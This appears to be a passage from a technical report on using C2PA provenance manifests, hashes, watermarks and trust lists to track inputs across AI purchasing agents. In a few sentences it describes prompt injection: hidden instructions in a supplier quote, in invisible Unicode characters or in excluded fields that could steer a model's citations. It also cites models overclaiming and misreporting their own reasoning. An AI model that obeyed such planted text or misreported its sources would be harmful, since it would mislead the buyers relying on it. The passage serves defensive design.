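Assuming a fixed size per manifest underestimates the size of later manifests, because each ingredient assertion has an `ingredientDeltas` entry for every ingredient reference further back. With three separate inputs over five steps, the final manifest would contain 360 entries. Each includes an address of about 100 characters, so the addresses alone would add 36 kB. Across all 364 manifests, the addresses would add about 0.13 MB, which is small compared with the total.

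Sharing saves less space in a long conversation because every output carries its own store. If an agent produces 50 outputs, each drawing on all the earlier ones, the last store contains only 50 manifests, but the 50 stores together contain 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 manifests, or about 5.1 MB.

A claim generator can compress manifests, although hashes and signatures hardly compress. C2PA's implementation guidance also allows the generator to replace the embedded store with a link to an external one when size matters. The output then carries little more than a web address, but the validator needs network access and a server that still has the store. The link must replace the whole store, because an ingredient assertion can refer only to manifests in its own store. As a partial alternative, the `data` field can point to an earlier output on the web and include that output's hash.

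The same guidance recommends creating manifests as infrequently as possible, at significant events such as an export, because signing takes work and may involve online services. For the purchase, this would mean signing the finished summary and memo but not each draft.

### Inputs that may not have mattered

An image editor can produce a definite list of ingredients because it opened each file and placed each layer. A language model works from its context, which is everything the host program sends it for a response, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Suppose the research agent's context contains the three quotes, the company's purchasing policy and an old memo from March, when the chairs cost 91 euros. The summary recommends supplier B. The old price may have made 88.50 look like a bargain, or it may have had no effect, and the host program cannot determine which.

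C2PA's definition of `inputTo` requires only that a process used the ingredient as input, so the host program can truthfully list the March memo whether or not it affected the result. A reader may take the entry to mean that the memo did affect the result. The company could test for an effect by removing the memo and running the model again. But a model can give different outputs for the same input, so the test would need many runs for each ingredient.

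The host program can list everything in the context without relying on the model, because it assembled the context. But the resulting lists are long, which makes the quotes hard to find, and listing everything may copy records of confidential documents into a file that leaves the company. If the average output lists ten inputs instead of three, the worst case over five steps rises from 364 manifests to 111,111.

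Listing only the sources the model cites gives a much shorter record. However, the model can overlook a source or cite one it didn't use, and supplier B's quote could contain a hidden instruction to cite no other supplier. Even an accurate list may omit what a buyer needs. A summary that recommends supplier B might cite only quote B, but the buyer would need quotes A and C as evidence that the agent compared prices.

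The host program could also list the files and tool results that it observed the agent reading. The list can include sources that never entered the model's context. If the agent runs a script that reads a spreadsheet of delivery costs and prints one total, the model receives only the total, although the spreadsheet determined it.

| Policy | March memo | Quotes A and C | Delivery spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
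| List everything in the context | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| List what the model cites | Listed if the model cites it | Possibly missing | Listed if the model cites it |
| List what the host program saw being read | Listed if the agent opened it during the run | Listed | Listed if the host program can see what the script reads |

### Observed and declared links in K-Dense BYOK

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant of the same name that runs on a scientist's own computer. The application logs every tool call its agent makes, recording the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files it read or wrote, with a hash of each file's contents. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. Brueckner and colleagues argue that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent, and they cite earlier research which found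 that models give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning.

The application labels each link between a step and a file:

- **Observed:** the tool named the file it worked on, or a comparison of the working folder before and after a command showed the change.
- **Inferred:** the comparison showed a change, but a neighbouring step might have caused it.
- **Declared:** the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

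A host program could use the same labels for ingredients. It could put the files and tool results it observed among the created assertions, and the model's citations among the gathered ones, which the signer doesn't vouch for. C2PA's ingredient assertion has no field for how the claim generator learned of a link, so the label would have to go in the free-text description or a custom assertion. The purchasing agent could then require an observed link for every price.

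The application can't track what a script does internally. It detects changed files by comparing them before and after the script runs, so it is better at finding the script's outputs than the inputs an ingredient list needs, such as the delivery spreadsheet. The application also doesn't record steps that run on remote computers. When one agent passes work to a helper agent, the application collects the helper's record but misses any work the helper passes on.

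The log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent's commands run with the scientist's permissions, so a command might be able to alter the log even though no tool exists for doing so. A company that adopted this design could reduce the risk by signing each entry with a key that the agent's commands can't access.

Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the vendor, compared the assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. They scored the finished files, not the log, so the results don't measure how often the labels are right. Their earlier benchmark of nine models gives some reason to distrust declared links, because overclaiming was the most common failure, found in 31.4% of assessments. However, that figure covers scientific work in general rather than lists of sources.

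### Lineage records in NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records an agent's model calls, tool calls, and file and network activity in a signed package, but not the model's internal reasoning. Links between runs are "observed" if the software recorded them as they happened and "inferred" if it worked them out afterwards from the structure of the run.

In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call. However, its average completeness was 0.652 across all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because it does not yet capture some types of event. If an input is missing from a list of observed inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not read it.

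NovaFabric's index also allows forward searches, which a C2PA chain does not support by itself because ingredient references lead only backwards, from the order to the quotes. If supplier B admits that it sent the wrong price, the company will want to find every memo and order that relied on the quote, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls a "blast-radius" query. In tests that followed links for five steps through a graph of 10 million links, 99% of these queries finished within 45.5 milliseconds. With 100 million links, the figure was 167.9 milliseconds, based on 30 queries.

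The search can leave out links that represent delegated work, on the assumption that a delegated task is causally independent of the main one. That assumption would fail in the chairs example because the research agent hands its summary to the writing agent, so a search that skipped the handover could miss the memo and the order. The signed packages in the current release also don't preserve the parent-child links between runs that the design calls for.

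NovaFabric can also flag a model's statement as "ungrounded" when no tool result precedes it on the path to the answer. This would catch a price that the research agent invented without calling any supplier's tool, but not the miscopied 85.80, because supplier B's quote comes before the summary.

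## Hard bindings to exact bytes

The hard binding is the hash that ties a manifest to an asset's exact bytes. The byte checks that host programs record for ingredients depend on it. Without it, the signature would protect the manifest's assertions about the memo but not the memo itself, and anyone could move the manifest to a different PDF.

C2PA's limit of one hard binding per manifest prevents contradictions. If one binding covered the whole memo and another covered only its first page, validators might reach different results about whether the file was valid. The limit also requires the signer to decide what the asset is. Supplier B's tool result contains the quote twice, so the signer has to choose whether to bind the text copy, the structured copy or the whole message.

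Some files bundle several complete files, such as a photograph with a short video attached. C2PA lets the manifest of such a file include an extra assertion with a hash for each part. This assertion doesn't count as a hard binding, and the validator checks it only if the main hash fails. The signer can mark a part as optional, so that removing the video doesn't invalidate the photograph.

### Byte ranges and exclusions

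The simplest method, which suits a PDF, hashes the file's bytes in order. The manifest contains this hash and is normally inside the file. If the hash covered the whole file, writing it into the manifest would change the file and make the hash wrong. The hard binding therefore lists an exclusion range, which gives the starting position and length of the manifest so that the hash can skip it. In C2PA's example, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long.

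The host program doesn't know how long the manifest will be until it has signed it, so it works in several steps:

1. It reserves space in the memo, with some zero bytes to spare.
2. It hashes everything outside that space.
3. It records the hash and the exclusion range in the hard-binding assertion, then builds and signs the claim.
4. It writes the manifest into the reserved space and leaves the rest as zeros.

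The validator skips the same range, hashes the remaining bytes and compares the results.

C2PA lists the byte ranges that the hash excludes, so the hash covers any added content by default. Its implementation guidance rejects listing the covered ranges instead, because an attacker could then add content outside them and alter what people see while the hash still matched.

Exclusions can be misused, so C2PA limits them to the manifest, its padding and metadata, such as an unverified user name. The signer must ensure that nothing an attacker could put in the excluded ranges would materially change how software interprets the asset. If a validator finds permitted exclusions beyond the manifest and its padding, it issues an informational notice, not a failure. C2PA also warns that an attacker may be able to replace some of the padding.

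These limits are harder to apply when a language model reads the asset. A photo viewer shows the same picture whatever the user-name field contains. But a host program might pass every field of a tool result to the model, which could then follow a sentence in an excluded field as an instruction. If supplier B excluded a time field because intermediate servers update it, the research agent's host program should remove that field before passing the quote to the model.

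The memo needs no extra exclusions. The writing agent finishes the PDF before its host program signs it, and the purchasing agent only reads it. Base64, the usual way to put a file inside a JSON message, preserves every byte. If a manager adds a comment and saves the file, the hash will no longer match, and the company will need a new manifest.

If the writing agent sends the memo as a web address, the hard binding doesn't stop someone from replacing the file there, because the new PDF could have its own valid manifest. The purchasing agent could detect the switch if the writing agent's message included a hash of the memo along with the address.

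### Images, videos and collections

JPEG, PNG and GIF files consist of labelled blocks, which C2PA calls boxes. C2PA strongly recommends hashing these formats by box instead of by byte range. If supplier B's tool returned a PNG photograph of the chair, the hard binding would list the boxes in order, with a hash for each box or group of neighbouring boxes. The signer could mark a box of descriptive text as excluded. Because the list refers to boxes by name and not by position, a program could later lengthen that text without changing the other hashes. Validation fails if the boxes are out of order or if the file contains a box that isn't on the list.

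MP4 videos and related formats have boxes inside other boxes, so the exclusion list identifies each one by its path. The hash also includes the position of every top-level box that isn't wholly excluded, so rearranging those boxes changes the hash.

For a long video, the claim generator can use a Merkle tree. It hashes each chunk of the video, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. The manifest stores one row of this tree. Each chunk comes with the neighbouring hashes that a player needs to recalculate the matching hash in that row, so the player can check the first minute before downloading the rest. C2PA has separate rules for live video.

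A Merkle tree could also help agents check part of a long tool result, although C2PA defines it only for MP4 and related formats. Suppose supplier B signs the root for a catalogue of 4,096 prices. To prove that one price is in the catalogue, the supplier would send the price and 12 hashes, because 2¹² = 4,096. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 384 bytes. They would not prove that the catalogue has no cheaper offer for the same chair.

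One manifest can also cover a collection of files, such as a folder containing the three quotes. It lists each file's location and a hash of all its bytes. However, the list doesn't have to include every file in the folder, and C2PA warns that an attacker could add files without invalidating the binding. If someone added a fake fourth quote, a research agent that read the whole folder would include it. The host program can prevent this by opening only the files on the list. Putting the quotes in a ZIP archive also works, because the manifest then also contains a hash of the archive's index, and adding a file changes the index.

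### Different bytes for the same quote

JSON allows many ways of writing the same data, and each produces a different hash. The two lines below give the same price, the first in 14 bytes and the second in 16.

```json
{"price":88.5}
{"price": 88.50}
```

Suppose supplier B signs the second line. The research agent's host program reads it into memory, where the price is just a number, and later writes it out again for another program. Much software would write the first line instead. The price would still be correct, but the hard binding would fail. If this happened every day, the company would probably start ignoring the failures, including any caused by real tampering.

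One solution is canonical serialisation, agreeing on a single way to write the same data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and fixes the format of numbers. Both lines above would become `{"price":88.5}`. Supplier B would hash that form, and anyone with the data could reproduce the hash. C2PA requires claim generators to write claims in a deterministic form of CBOR, but its hard bindings do not put JSON content into a canonical form.

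The weakness of this approach is that every program has to follow the rules in exactly the same way. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) addresses this problem for embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI search systems use to represent the meaning of a text. Wanger's protocol, VectorPin, signs each embedding in a fixed byte format, and its Python and Rust versions must pass the same test cases to ensure that they produce identical bytes. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin does not protect against someone who has the private key or who gets a malicious embedding signed.

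A related project, SchemaPin, signs the JSON definitions of MCP tools so that a client can check a definition before calling the tool. That would cover the description of `get_quote` but not the prices it returns.

The other solution is to sign the bytes as sent and keep them. The host program would store supplier B's original quote, about 100 bytes, and check the hash against that copy. Nobody has to agree on a format, but the software must take the price from the stored copy, not from another version of the message.

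MCP sends the quote twice, once as text and once as structured data. The text copy is JSON inside a JSON string. A program that rewrites the surrounding message may escape the string differently, but decoding it still gives the same characters. In the structured copy, rewriting may change the characters themselves. Supplier B could therefore sign the text copy, and the host program could read the price from it and ignore the structured copy.

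For the purchase, keeping the bytes seems better because the quotes are short, an ingredient assertion can embed them, and an auditor can see exactly what the supplier sent. Canonical serialisation is more useful when a database stores the individual values and nobody keeps the original message.

Supplier B also needs a place to put the manifest. For structured text, version 2.4 of the standard includes a method that puts the manifest or its web address in a comment. The documentation for *c2pa-structured-text*, a library that implements this method, lists comment styles for Python, JavaScript, SQL, HTML and other formats, but not for JSON, which has no comments. Supplier B could instead send the manifest as a separate item in the tool result's `content` list, if the buyer's software were set up to look for it there. The quote would then need no exclusion range.

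### Manifests hidden in plain text

The research agent's summary is plain text, which has no header or comment to hold a manifest. Version 2.3 added a method for such text that uses invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes 256 variation selectors. These normally follow another character and select one of its forms, such as a plain or coloured heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can encode any binary data as one selector per byte.

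Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the hidden characters at the end of the text, starting with a short header that identifies the format. A person reading the summary would see nothing unusual. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, 16 of the selectors take three bytes and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common, the average is (16 × 3 + 240 × 4)/256, or about 3.9 bytes for each byte of the manifest. A 4 kB manifest would add almost 16 kB to a summary that might be only 1 kB long.

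Constable and Hadley (2026), who work on Unicode but do not write on behalf of any committee, argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard's requirements for variation selectors. They also point out that Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier kinds of invisible markup, including language tags. However, they accept that the hidden characters are unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library, describes the method as one to use only where no other way of embedding a manifest is feasible.

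Encypher says the hidden manifest survives copying and pasting, but its description includes no test results for copying, tokenizers or filters. The outcomes below follow from the format and C2PA's validation rules, so applications may behave differently in practice.

| What someone copies from the signed summary | What happens to the manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | It comes along if the application keeps invisible characters | Valid |
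| The first paragraph | It stays behind | Unsigned text |
| The last paragraph, including the hidden characters | It comes along, but its position is wrong | Rejected, if possible with a notice that the text is a fragment |
| All of it, into a longer document | It comes along, but the text around it is different | Rejected |

Unicode normalisation causes a less obvious problem. The "ü" in "Zürich" can be stored as one character or as a "u" followed by a character for the dots. To allow for this, the validator removes the hidden manifest and converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFC before hashing it. But the exclusion range gives the manifest's position in the text as stored. If a program splits an "ü" that comes before the manifest into two characters, the manifest starts one byte later than the range specifies.

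Under C2PA's procedure, the validator compares the positions before it normalises the text, and rejects the asset if they don't match. Read literally, the procedure would reject a summary whose meaning and appearance were unchanged. The later conversion to NFC would help only when the change didn't alter the text's length, such as when a program reordered two accents on a letter. Plain English text usually avoids the problem because it contains few such characters.

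The next obstacle is the tokenizer, which splits text into the words, parts of words or single bytes that a language model processes as tokens. Some tokenizers might drop the selectors or replace them with a marker for unknown characters, while others would break them into bytes. At one to four tokens per selector, a 4 kB manifest would add roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens to a summary of a few hundred tokens. The extra tokens wouldn't help the model, because it can't reliably verify a signature by reading it.

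A security filter might remove the manifest before it reaches the tokenizer. Attackers can use invisible characters to give a model instructions that people don't see, so deleting them all is a sensible defence. Doing so would leave the summary's visible words intact but unsigned, and because C2PA is opt-in, the writing agent's host program would have no sign that a manifest had ever existed. A filter that removed only some of the selectors would damage the manifest, and the validator would reject it.

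The host program should extract and validate the manifest, remove it from the text, and then apply the filter. This works only if no earlier program has already filtered the text. Telling the filter to ignore C2PA manifests wouldn't be safe, because an attacker could add the correct header to a hidden instruction.

Agents can mostly avoid these difficulties. The hidden-character method is meant for text that people copy between systems without a file. An A2A text part already has a metadata field, which could hold the manifest or its address. The two agents' software would have to agree on the field's format, but the summary would contain no hidden characters.

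### From delivered bytes to model input

A successful check shows that the host program received the bytes that supplier B signed. It doesn't show that the model read them. After the check, the host program still has to turn the quote into part of a prompt, and each step can introduce an error:

- **Truncation:** the quote ends with a note that 88.50 euros applies only to orders of at least 500 chairs. The host program shortens long tool results, and the note disappears.
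- **Reformatting:** supplier B writes the total as "17.700", the German notation for 17,700. The host program converts it to 17.7.
- **Insertion:** a template for comparing quotes puts supplier B's price under supplier A's name.

The hard binding matches in all three cases. Even a careful model could then recommend the wrong supplier, and checking the quotes' signatures would reveal no problem.

For video, C2PA's rules also cover playback. A player must validate each portion before showing it. If the viewer fast-forwards and the player can't validate what it is showing, it must make that clear. A host program could apply the same principle to prompts by labeling text as verified only if it copied the text unchanged from a signed quote, and treating anything it shortened or reformatted as unverified.

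The host program could also save the exact prompt and record it as an ingredient of the summary. An auditor could then compare the prompt with the signed quotes and find all three errors. This would work only if the host program saved what it actually sent. If the company rents its model, the saved prompt might also differ from what the model read, because the provider might add its own instructions or drop older messages.

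## Soft bindings that recover a lost manifest

A validator can check a hard binding only if it has the manifest, and many programs drop the manifest when they process a file. A soft binding is an identifier that comes from the content itself, so it can survive changes to the file's bytes and help a validator find a stored copy of the manifest.

Suppose supplier B's tool returns a photograph of the chair with its quote, and the company's document system converts the photograph to a smaller JPEG, dropping the manifest. If supplier B kept a copy of the manifest in a manifest repository, a searchable store of manifests, the purchasing agent's host program may still be able to retrieve it.

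### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a hash that tolerates small changes. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes methods that reduce a picture to a simpler version and hash that, so a resized copy gives the same or nearly the same result. Computing a fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, so supplier B could fingerprint photographs it took years ago. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and an attacker can create such a collision deliberately.

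An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels or sound. An encoder adds it and a decoder reads it back, usually as an identification number. Supplier B would have to add the watermark before sending the photograph, but could then give each copy its own number. Attackers can remove a watermark or, with more effort, copy it into a different picture.

### The recovery procedure

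C2PA defines a web interface for these searches, the Soft Binding Resolution API. To recover the photograph's manifest, the host program would:

1. Read the watermark's number, or compute the fingerprint.
2. Send that value and the algorithm's name to the repository's `/matches/byBinding` address. It can also upload the photograph to `/matches/byContent` and let the repository do the work.
3. Receive a list of matching manifest identifiers, at most ten by default. Each can have a similarity score from 0 to 100 and the address of another repository that holds the manifest.
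4. Download the manifest from `/manifests/{manifestId}`.
5. Validate the manifest as usual and check that it belongs to this photograph.

The interface sets no minimum match score, so each company has to choose its own. The last step matters because a recovered manifest can have a valid signature and still describe a different picture. If someone copied the watermark from supplier B's photograph into a picture of a better chair, the search would return supplier B's manifest. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the fingerprint of the picture being checked. That would detect a different chair but might miss a small alteration.

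The host program also has to know which repository to ask. C2PA describes a shared ledger that maps soft bindings to repositories. It also keeps a list of approved algorithms, and soft bindings must use one of them, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms*. In November 2026, the list had 57 entries, 48 of them watermarks. Only nine gave the address of a search service, and one of those services was a demonstration that signed its manifests with test certificates. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a service for the company's TrustMark watermark, but the TrustMark entries on the list don't include its address.

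One of C2PA's use cases resembles a chain of agents. A company receives a photograph with a manifest, adds a watermark and stores the manifest in its own repository. Older software then strips the manifest from the file. Finally, a newer program reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and records it as an ingredient of the finished file, which restores the link to the photographer.

### Recovery and proof

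Supporters of the standard call a manifest with this kind of backup a durable Content Credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends combining watermarks with fingerprints, since one may survive when the other doesn't.

However, C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. A soft binding is meant to keep matching after the content changes. If someone edits the photograph to hide a crack in the chair's leg, the watermark will probably still lead to the original picture's manifest.

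Young and colleagues worked through what a validator could conclude from checking the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint together. They listed 60 combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the signer had signed, and those 20 came down to two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest, and the hash matches.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

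Both depend on an exact hash. In the second, the watermark finds the manifest and the hash provides the proof. This works if a program removed only the manifest, but not for supplier B's photograph, because converting it to a smaller JPEG changed its bytes. The figure of 20 also doesn't measure how often recovery works, since the 60 combinations are not equally likely.

The report recommends combining a manifest signed in a secure environment with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy. It reserves fingerprints for manual investigations because of collisions and the cost of the database. It also advises against showing low-confidence results to the public, who may trust them too much. A host program could apply the same rule by labelling a photograph "verified" only if its hash matches the one in the recovered manifest.

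Attackers can also exploit a public watermark detector by submitting one altered copy after another until it returns the result they want, which security researchers call an oracle attack. An agent that told every sender whether it had found a watermark would give attackers the same opportunity. The report leaves open how to run manifest repositories, including whether they should be centralised.

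### A valid manifest and a watermark that contradicts it

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed that a picture's manifest and watermark can conflict even when each passes its own check. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and added a 256-bit Pixel Seal watermark to each. They then signed the same images with two manifests. The honest manifest recorded that a model had created the image. The misleading one listed an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor" and omitted the digital source type, leaving no mention of AI.

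All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic check. The watermark detector recovered 99.9% of the bits on average, and never less than 97.3%. When the researchers submitted an example to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, it displayed the image as human-edited. Its only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued themselves.

Their remedy is a joint check that flags a contradiction when the manifest is valid but does not disclose AI, and the detector recovers more than 75% of the watermark's bits. An image without the watermark would match about 50% of the bits by chance. They also created 1,500 more test cases by compressing, cropping or simulating a screenshot of each watermarked image before adding the misleading manifest. At least 90.2% of the bits survived in every image, and the joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

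The perfect score mainly reflects the strength of one watermark under mild processing. The study included no genuine photographs. If an attacker removed the watermark, only the misleading manifest would remain. That manifest lists just an edit, which breaks C2PA's rule about the first action. A forger could probably meet the rule by recording that the program opened an unsigned image, without mentioning AI.

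A contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty either. Young and colleagues describe the reverse attack, in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph so that a simple watermark check labels the whole picture synthetic. For supplier B's photograph, a contradiction would be a good reason to ask for an explanation, but not to reject the quote automatically.

### Too little room in a price

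The quote itself is much harder to mark than the photograph. A watermark can hold an identification number only if the content has a different version for each possible number, all with the same meaning. A 32-bit number, the size used by one watermark on C2PA's list, needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion, versions. The 12-character text `"price":88.5` has only a few, such as one with 88.50 or an extra space, and canonical serialisation would remove even those.

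A fingerprint has the opposite problem, because different quotes can produce matching fingerprints. One text fingerprint on C2PA's list removes punctuation and compares overlapping groups of four characters, so 88.50 and 885.0 would have the same fingerprint. In a summary of 1,000 characters, miscopying 88.50 as 85.80 would change only five of about 1,000 groups, so the wrong summary would almost certainly match the correct one's manifest. Supplier B might also send two customers identical quotes, and a search would then return both manifests.

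Longer text written by a model has more room. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The model favours green tokens, and a detector with the key counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, the chance that *n* tokens of ordinary text are all green is

p = (1/2)^n

The detector needs at least 17 tokens, all green, to get its false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. For a price that is six tokens long, the rate can't be lower than 1 in 64.

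*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark of this kind with a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The detector found it in 93.6% of 100-token texts and 99.4% of 200-token texts, so the research agent's summary would be long enough. But the detector returns only a yes or no, so the host program can't use the result to identify which manifest to retrieve.

### Text watermarks after paraphrase

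Researchers usually study paraphrase as an attack, but agents paraphrase routinely. The research agent rewrites the quotes as a summary, and the writing agent rewrites the summary as a memo.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text watermark. The detector found the watermark in only six of 30 original texts, and no longer found it in 58 of 59 paraphrases of those six. This is weak evidence by itself because the paraphrases came from so few texts, but larger tests also show that paraphrasing makes the watermark harder to detect. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark in which detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing.

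*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 91% to 22% for SemStamp, which marks whole sentences according to their meaning. Each sentence's mark depends on the sentence before, so splitting or merging sentences damages the mark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a newer watermark for models built from many specialised parts. It also lost much of its signal.

| Watermark | Rewritten by | Still detected | Reported by |
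|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Moderate paraphraser | 49.8% | WaterPark, cited by Tamim and Khan |
| SemStamp | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Li and colleagues |
| Newer watermark, OLMoE model | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | *WoE Wrote It?* |
| Newer watermark, DeepSeek model | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | *WoE Wrote It?* |
| VOW | GPT-5.6 Luna | Under 10% | Luan and colleagues |

The watermarks were tested on different texts and at different false-positive rates, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it suggests that a buyer could not rely on any of them after the text has been rewritten once.

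Some newer watermarks survive paraphrasing better. With AliMark, the model drafts several versions of each sentence and chooses one whose meaning, expressed as numbers, matches the next part of a secret sequence. The detector tries splitting and merging sentences to recover the original order. Li and colleagues found that AliMark outperformed earlier methods under most paraphrasing attacks. *PASA* (2026), which also ties its watermark to meaning, reports better results than methods based on individual tokens. But a watermark that survives rewriting will probably also survive a change from a correct price to a wrong one, so it would help show where a summary came from but not whether its figures were intact.

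### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic began watermarking text in 2026 to comply with European law. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that it uses a version of SynthID-Text. When several next words would work equally well, the model chooses among them using a secret key and the last few words instead of a random number. The watermark adds no hidden characters and needs no extra tokens.

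The method can add little watermark when only one answer is right, as in sums, factual passages and most code, so a JSON tool call or a table of prices would carry little or none. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will.

The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. It contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so it can't point to a manifest. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Likewise, if another company's model wrote the research summary and Claude rewrote it as the memo, the memo would carry Claude's mark and perhaps no trace of the first model.

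Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the watermark covers text from supported models through its API and its cloud partners, which includes most agents built on Claude. On some older models, changing the settings that control randomness can make the mark unreliable. In early December 2026 the detector was in private preview, open to groups such as regulators and researchers and to selected companies checking their own Claude output, so an ordinary company's purchasing agent could not count on access. Coverage also varies between suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio.

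### Attempts at public detection

Detecting an ordinary text watermark requires the secret key, so anyone without it must send the text to someone who has it. Publicly detectable watermarks were meant to remove this dependence by using a secret key to add the mark and a public key to detect it. In 2025, Fairoze and colleagues argued that an image watermark could in theory be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once, but that machine learning was not yet good enough to build one.

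Results for text have been discouraging too. Luan and colleagues tested a scheme that hides a digital signature in the choice of words. Detection reached 97.4%, but that was on texts of 1,000 tokens, and replacing some words with synonyms broke the scheme. The scheme also reduced the model's score on a coding test from 54.9% to zero.

VOW instead leaves the secret key with the provider. The person checking a text sends disguised pieces of it, and the provider returns the results with a proof that it used the key it had committed to earlier. The provider never sees the text and can't pass off a false result. This would let the company check a confidential memo, but a positive result can still mislead. The researchers built 1,000 texts without the key by asking the detector about two candidate words at each position, and all 1,000 passed as watermarked.

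### Looking up a record instead

For quotes and tool results, it would be simpler to store the signed manifest in a log and look it up by a record identifier or an exact hash. C2PA's guidance already suggests external repositories for formats that can't hold a manifest. The Soft Binding Resolution API can fetch a manifest by its identifier, and C2PA's list includes a plain SHA-256 hash, classified as a fingerprint, for text and other data. Supplier B could therefore use the existing API.

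With the first method, supplier B's tool would store the manifest and send its identifier beside the quote. With the second, the buyer's host program would hash the quote and search for the result. They fail in different circumstances:

| What happens to the quote | Lookup by identifier | Lookup by exact hash |
|---|---|---|
| A program drops the manifest only | Finds the record | Finds the record |
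| A program drops the manifest and the identifier | Fails | Finds the record |
| A program rewrites 88.50 as 88.5 | Finds the record, but the hard binding fails | Fails |
| A model summarises the quote | Works if the host program passes on the identifier | Fails |
| Someone attaches the identifier to a false quote | Finds the true quote's record, and the hard binding fails | Finds no record of the false quote |
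| The log goes offline or deletes the record | Fails | Fails |

The identifier suits agents better because it can survive rewriting if the host program carries it from hop to hop. The model shouldn't carry it, since a model could drop the identifier or follow a hidden instruction to cite a different one. If the log also keeps the original quote, the purchasing agent can read 88.50 there and ignore the figure in the summary. A watermark or fingerprint that led only to the manifest would not give the agent the price.

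Hashes of short quotes need protection from guessing. Anyone allowed to search the log could hash supplier B's usual quote with every price from 0.01 to 200 euros, only 20,000 possibilities, and see which one had a record. Supplier B can prevent this by including a long random number in each quote before signing it, just as random data protects redacted assertions. The number also gives otherwise identical quotes different hashes.

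The log's operator can't forge supplier B's signature, but it can withhold a record. A failed lookup might mean that the quote is false, that a program changed a space in its text, or that supplier B never registered it. For a 17,700-euro order, the company could require a successful lookup before paying and have the purchasing agent request a new quote if the lookup fails.

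## Trust lists, certification and validation

After the purchasing agent's host program finds supplier B's manifest, it must decide whether to rely on the signature. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and issue a certificate in supplier B's name. A validator therefore checks who issued the certificate, whether the signer used it while it was in force, and whether the issuer has cancelled it.

### From a signature to a verdict

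The C2PA Trust List contains certificate authorities, not signers. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, these authorities issue certificates to products that have passed C2PA's conformance program. Supplier B's signature on a quote comes with its certificate and those of any intermediate authorities. The validator therefore needs to store only the certificates at the top, called trust anchors, and check that supplier B's chain leads to one of them.

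Each certificate also has codes for the purposes it may serve. In version 2.2, C2PA introduced a code for signing claims, and the Trust List applies only to certificates with that code. Supplier B couldn't reuse its web server's certificate, which has a different code. A separate list covers time-stamp authorities, and a certificate for issuing time-stamps can't serve any other purpose.

A manifest can reach three states, each of which includes the one before:

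| State | Requirement | What it would tell the purchasing agent about a quote |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest has the right parts, and its assertions and ingredients follow the rules | Software can read the record, but anyone could have written it |
| Valid | The signature matches, the certificate was in force, and the validator has found no revocation | Nobody has changed the manifest since someone with this key signed it |
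| Trusted | The certificate leads to an anchor that the validator accepts | An accepted authority stands behind the signer's certificate |

Under these definitions, a trusted manifest can accompany an altered quote, because checking whether the hard binding matches the quote's bytes gives a separate result. The host program needs both results before it uses the price.

The middle state is less clear than the table suggests. Under version 2.3, a validator rejects a claim whose certificate doesn't lead to an accepted anchor, and checks the signature only if it hasn't rejected the claim. Read literally, this rule means an unknown signer's manifest could never become valid. The open-source C2PA library follows a more useful reading. Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState* lists the possible results as invalid, valid and trusted, and "valid" requires only a well-formed manifest that passes the cryptographic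 checks. The library may also return "invalid" when validation is switched off, so the company should check the detailed status codes before accusing a supplier of tampering.

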